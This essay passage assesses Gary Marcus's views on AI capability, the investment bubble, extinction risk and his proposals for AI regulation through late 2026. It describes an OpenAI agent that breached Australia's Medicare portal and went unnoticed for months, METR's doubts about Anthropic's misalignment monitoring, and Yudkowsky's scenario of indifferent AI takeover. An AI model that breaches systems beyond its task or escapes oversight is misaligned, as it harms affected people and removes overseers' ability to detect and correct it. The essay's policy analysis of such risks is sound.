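In July 2025, two years after the episode, Mounk published *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, an essay attacking three claims he kept finding in respectable newspapers and magazines: that AI is incompetent, that it is merely a "stochastic parrot", and that its economic impact has been vastly overstated. He did not mention Marcus, who holds milder versions of some of these views.

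Mounk replied to the charge of incompetence by listing what chatbots do well, from translation to coding, though he conceded that they still make up quotations. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," an influential 2021 paper, argued that language models string words together by probability, without understanding them. Mounk accepted that the models work by prediction but denied that this made them any less important. He argued that if a chatbot can do in moments what used to take skilled people weeks, it will change the world regardless of how it works.

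Mounk added that human understanding may depend on matching patterns too. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by calculating vast numbers of possible positions. A language model instead uses past games to predict which move feels right, which Mounk thought was closer to how Kasparov played.

Mounk's point about results is sound, and the mathematics of 2026 has strengthened it. His chess comparison is weaker, because a grandmaster recognises promising moves and then calculates where they lead, and Marcus told Hoffmann that generative AI fails at the formal reasoning chess requires. Mounk also doesn't mention that the mechanism matters in practice, because anyone relying on a system needs some idea of where it will fail.

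### Hype and profits

Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Marcus observed that it had hardly moved Anthropic's share price. Whether a technology is capable and whether it makes money are different questions, and he has made separate predictions about the money. His August 2023 essay "What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?" raised the possibility of financial disappointment. By July 2024, in the essay on AlphaProof, he fully expected the bubble to begin to burst within 12 months. He argued that the models had plateaued, still made silly errors and had no killer app, and that no company had a moat (an advantage its rivals couldn't copy).

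The 12 months passed without a crash. There was a backlash in August 2025, however, which Lichtenberg (2025), in *'It's almost tragic'*, thought validated Marcus. OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5, Altman had talked about bubbles, and an MIT survey had found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. According to the notes in Zuckerman's *Govern or Be Governed*, Marcus said at a conference that autumn that the bubble might have started to burst in August. Investors kept putting in money for another year.

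Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, admitted that the high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, but now he could cite falling prices. Over six months, shares in Nvidia had fallen 29%, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, and he thought it would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. But Marcus linked the falls partly to upheaval at the top of Nvidia, so they are a poor measure of whether the technology works. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is also weak evidence of failure, unless investors are badly wrong.

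His evidence on profits is better. He wrote that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, except for one quarter when Anthropic received heavy subsidies, and that the Claude 5.5 models alone had reportedly cost $10 billion to develop.

A very popular product could still lose money. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). If one in twenty paid $20 a month, that would bring in $14.4 billion a year. Developing one family of models at the reported cost of Claude 5.5 would use $10 billion of that, leaving $4.4 billion for running the models and everything else. The share of paying users is invented, and the calculation leaves out business customers.

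Marcus also warned in 2023 that companies training similar models on similar data would end up in price wars, and three years later he reported that prices were lower and competition was fiercer. This is bad for shareholders but good for everyone who uses the models. He has never said that AI in general is worthless, and he accepts that it could someday be a trillion-dollar annual market, but he thinks this will take "a different kind of AI that is reliable and trustworthy".

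Mounk expected the existing kind of AI to pay off eventually. He argued that large productivity gains come slowly because organisations have to change before they can use a new technology, which might also explain some of the failed pilots. Henriques (2026), in *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem*, also treats the question as one of timing. Mounk's precedent was the dot-com crash of 2000, after which the internet transformed the economy and the Nasdaq share index rose to four times its pre-crash level. The index took 15 years to return to its pre-crash peak, however, so the precedent is less comforting for investors who bought at the top.

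## Why Marcus feared advanced AI, and the oversight he proposed

Apart from the superintelligence that someone might one day build by another method, Marcus feared a nearer danger: people might give unreliable systems enough power to do serious damage. That is how he could rate chatbots so poorly and still be alarmed by them. As a rough formula:

expected harm = N × p × h

Here N is the number of actions a system takes, p is the chance that an action goes seriously wrong, and h is the average damage when one does. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending emails or running code) makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, it makes one a day. A successor that is ten times as reliable but handles 10 million tasks a day will make 100. Connecting it to bank accounts or a power grid also raises h. The numbers are invented, but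 they illustrate how a company could improve its models every year and still increase the danger.

The two dangers differ in urgency. At the Senate hearing, according to the official transcript, Marcus guessed that AGI might be 50 years away, and said of long-term risk that he didn't think "that's where we are right now". He thought there was time to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, which is far more pressing for anyone who expects today's methods to produce it within a few years. But he wanted rules for existing products immediately. Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, had alarmed him by advising the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Marcus expected Microsoft to temporarily withdraw it. When the company didn't, he largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy.

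### How his estimate of the danger moved

Marcus discussed extinction most fully in *Will AI Destroy Us?*, the transcript of a 2023 podcast discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that engineers will keep making AI more capable until it is smarter than humanity. He said that nobody understands these systems well enough to choose what they want, and that a much smarter machine that doesn't care about people will use the world's resources for its own ends, probably killing people.

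Marcus agreed that machines smarter than people would come, perhaps in 10 years, perhaps in 100 or more, and that a programmer who asks for X may get something slightly different. But he saw no reason to assume that such machines would want something that led to our deaths, or that they would be able to kill everyone. He pointed out that some people live in Antarctica and that people respond differently to any pathogen.

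That is a fair reply to the threat of a plague, but Antarctica wouldn't help in another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which machines build so many power plants that the Earth's surface becomes too hot for people. His argument doesn't require the machines to be hostile, only indifferent and very capable. He and Marcus disagreed mainly about how capable machines could become before anyone stopped them, and Marcus thought that GPT-4's successor would be nowhere near capable enough to pose such a threat.

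They also proposed different remedies. Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty to confine the chips used for training AI to licensed, monitored data centres, with a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by force. Marcus thought the world was not close to needing this, but he wanted governments to start drafting treaties, because by the time a serious threat appeared there might be too many commercial interests and too few institutions to deal with it.

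His view of extinction has hardly changed since. In 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the *Times Literary Supplement*, and argued that people would fight back and survive, though with casualties. On 9 September 2026, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he wrote, "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He gave no figure for either. The catastrophes he had in mind were AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

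Marcus's remedy changed over time. In 2023 he told the senators that he had taken the open letter's call for a six-month pause "spiritually, not literally", and that he wanted a moratorium on mass deployment without a good safety case. By September 2026 he wanted companies to pause building, "or at least deploying", any AI that people couldn't trust, and he called for a public boycott. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had just estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%, and had written that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus thought such people might be exaggerating the risk, but he took the lack of a plan seriously.

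A week later, in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), he objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By standard estimates, a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people. Covid-19 killed between 19 and 36 million, including unexplained deaths, so even an AI-assisted pandemic on that scale would kill roughly a tenth as many people. By then, he added, most of the world would support closing data centres or even bombing them. The comparison is useful for thinking about people's misuse of AI, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because it assumes that the worst case resembles Covid and that shutting down the machines would still be possible.

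Marcus insisted that the trouble with current machines was that they were unreliable, not that they were "too smart". He proposed making AI deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. He noted that no search engine had ever unexpectedly hacked a website, but search engines mostly can't do such things, whether they are deterministic or not. A language model that always picks the most probable next token is also deterministic, and it can be wrong every time. He needs a system whose behaviour people can predict and check, which is much harder to build.

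METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published evidence in October 2026 that partly supports Marcus. In its "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July, mainly because their capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

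This agrees with Marcus that the danger was not yet extreme and that the companies couldn't show their systems were trustworthy. But if limited capability is what keeps the risk low, smarter models will be more dangerous unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. His doubts about scaling were therefore reassuring only while progress was slow. His distinction between "too smart" and "too unreliable" also matters less than he suggests, because an untrustworthy system can do more harm if it is smart.

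### What he asked the Senate for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus first proposed a safety review, like those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before any system was released to a very large number of people. He said "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it" if a company was going to introduce something to 100 million people.

He gave more detail a month later in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his written answers to follow-up questions. A company planning a large release would submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. Outside experts would examine it, as in scientific peer review, and could demand more data or further safeguards. The regulator could refuse a licence. Small releases for research would need little more than registration.

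It is hard to decide what exactly the reviewers would approve, because a model, unlike a drug, can quickly gain new abilities after approval. In Marcus's own example, OpenAI added plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services about a month after releasing GPT-4. Other developers soon built Auto-GPT, open-source software that let the model use the internet and write code with little supervision. A review of GPT-4 alone could have missed these additions. Marcus wanted an outside agency to demand reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released a product like Auto-GPT, but with open-source software it isn't obvious who would submit the safety case or how a regulator would recall the copies.

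Partly in response to this, he proposed a second reform, a "nimble monitoring agency" that would keep watching systems after release and have the authority to recall them. He thought it should have cabinet rank because the risks were too many and too technical for existing agencies to handle separately. In the written answers he also proposed audits after release, with companies legally required to cooperate, and a duty to license and watermark AI systems so that investigators could trace harm to its source.

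Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely mainly on existing regulators. A company that uses AI to sort invoices would not have to follow the rules for one that uses it to screen job applicants. But Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Somebody therefore has to examine a general-purpose model itself as well as its uses.

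The third reform was public money for safety research. Marcus wanted governments to fund AI that could reason about what it was doing and about human values, instead of funding ever bigger models. He also wanted tools for detecting misinformation and surges in cybercrime. Eventually, he said, the world might need an international, neutral laboratory like CERN, but devoted to AI safety. He had proposed a CERN for AI in *The New York Times* in 2017, to little response. Such a laboratory would have no power over companies, but it could give regulators expertise independent of the firms they regulated. It would need access to the companies' models, or computers large enough to train comparable ones.

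Marcus had proposed the international agency in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an article published in *The Economist* on 18 April 2023 and written with Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student at Stanford. They wanted a global, neutral non-profit supported by governments, large technology companies and society at large. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they cited as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights, and the milder International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises states.

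These are very different models, and Marcus did not say how the new agency would get the power to inspect anyone. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how it could acquire authority over other countries, Marcus replied that this was "probably over my pay grade". He did say why companies might cooperate. Training an AI model is expensive, and they wouldn't want to train a separate one for each of 190 countries. That gives them a reason to want common rules, though not necessarily strict ones.

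Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* attacked the plan on libertarian grounds. Marcus and Reuel had suggested the agency could consider how governments might penalise the wide-scale spread of misinformation. The foundation replied that any president or king who wanted to silence critics could then cite the agency's experts. It also argued that the IAEA has limited, measurable goals, while countless people use generative AI for purposes nobody can list in advance.

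The point about speech is good, and an agency that didn't decide what is true would be safer. The point about countless users is weaker. Inspectors wouldn't have to visit them all, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models. Altman told the senators much the same, and added that the limited supply of chips gave the United States a way to set international standards.

### Capture, delay and China

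Regulatory capture happens when an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Senator Josh Hawley told the witnesses that this usually happened, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus didn't want to rule out lawsuits, but said they could take a decade or more. Existing law might also fail to cover a foreign actor who produced billions of pieces of misinformation, none of which did much harm alone.

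Marcus himself had raised regulatory capture at the hearing, describing it as a way to keep out small competitors while "nothing really happens". In June he wrote an essay about it, reprinted as *Controlling AI* (2023). Altman had surprised him before the hearing by supporting an international agency, and Marcus believed that Altman was at least partly sincere. He argued that Altman's sincerity didn't matter, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models as it liked. He worried that politicians were meeting technology executives with hardly any scientists present. As safeguards, he proposed including independent voices when the rules were written, audits by outsiders and strong liability laws.

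Those measures would help, but Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that an agency without enough money and scientific expertise would be helpless, and that the companies would "run circles around" it. Outside experts are independent only if someone other than the companies can pay them. Marcus's plan for public research is more relevant here than he said, because it could train people who might work for the regulator.

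Blumenthal also worried that the world wouldn't wait while the United States paused. Marcus answered by separating research from mass deployment. He said American laboratories could keep up with foreign rivals, and companies could release a product to a million or even 10 million people, but not to 100 million or a billion until someone had checked it. Problems would then show up while there was still time to "close the barn doors". This reply is sensible for a medical chatbot, where harm grows with the number of users, but it works less well for an agent that can break into computers, because one copy in a laboratory may be enough to cause harm.

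By 2026 Marcus also wanted to pause the building of some systems, which brought back the objection about China. He answered, "It is time to make a deal with China." He thought this was obvious, but each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping the deal. Yudkowsky had at least proposed one, which was to monitor data centres. Talks were possible. PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026) links to a lesson from September that lists AI among the top subjects of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

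### The rules by December 2026

The European Union has come closest to the second of Marcus's reforms. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). The Commission can therefore inspect and recall models, but the Act doesn't require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, as an FDA for AI would.

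Congress had still not agreed on meaningful safeguards by mid-September, more than three years after the hearing, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking the Senate to vote on their regulation bill, which Marcus supported. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported that the president had rejected calls for more oversight after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown.

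Amodei then outlined a law in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would apply earlier in development than the review Marcus proposed in 2023, which applied to release, but Amodei opposes the general pause that many critics want.

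Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor could. But a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. By Marcus's standard, the more important questions are who writes the details, who does the testing and whether small developers get lighter requirements. Leaving the companies to regulate themselves would give them even more influence than a captured agency would.

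On 29 September, the day Trump met technology executives, Marcus said in an interview that self-regulation was not enough for AI safety (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). PBS News Hour Classroom lists independent evaluators among his recommendations. The following week, he said that White House safety frameworks were also insufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

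### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026).

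Marcus's safety review could have helped if the agent was already a widely available product. Examiners could have asked what stopped it from attacking other computers, as he wanted someone to ask about Auto-GPT, and they might have demanded tighter limits on its internet access. If OpenAI was still testing the agent, his 2023 plan would probably have required only registration. The EU's law may have a similar gap, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026).

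A monitoring agency would have had a better chance of shortening the three months of silence. It could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw the agent or restrict its access, but only once it knew about the breach. Marcus proposed audits and greater transparency, but neither guarantees prompt notice. He would have needed to add a duty to report serious incidents to both the regulator and the victims within days.

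Safety research might eventually produce agents that stay within their instructions, or better tools for noticing when they don't. An American agency would have no automatic duty to warn the Australian government about the breach, so an international agency could have been useful for that. But even an agency with the IAEA's inspection rights would have depended on OpenAI's records, or on an inspector who happened to look at the right time, to detect the breach. Lawsuits would have come even later, because Australia couldn't sue over a breach it didn't know about.

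Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the labs fits this case better than anything Marcus suggested in 2023. An evaluator with access to the agent's logs could have found the breach in June, whether or not the agent was on sale. The law would also have needed to let the evaluator tell someone outside the company.
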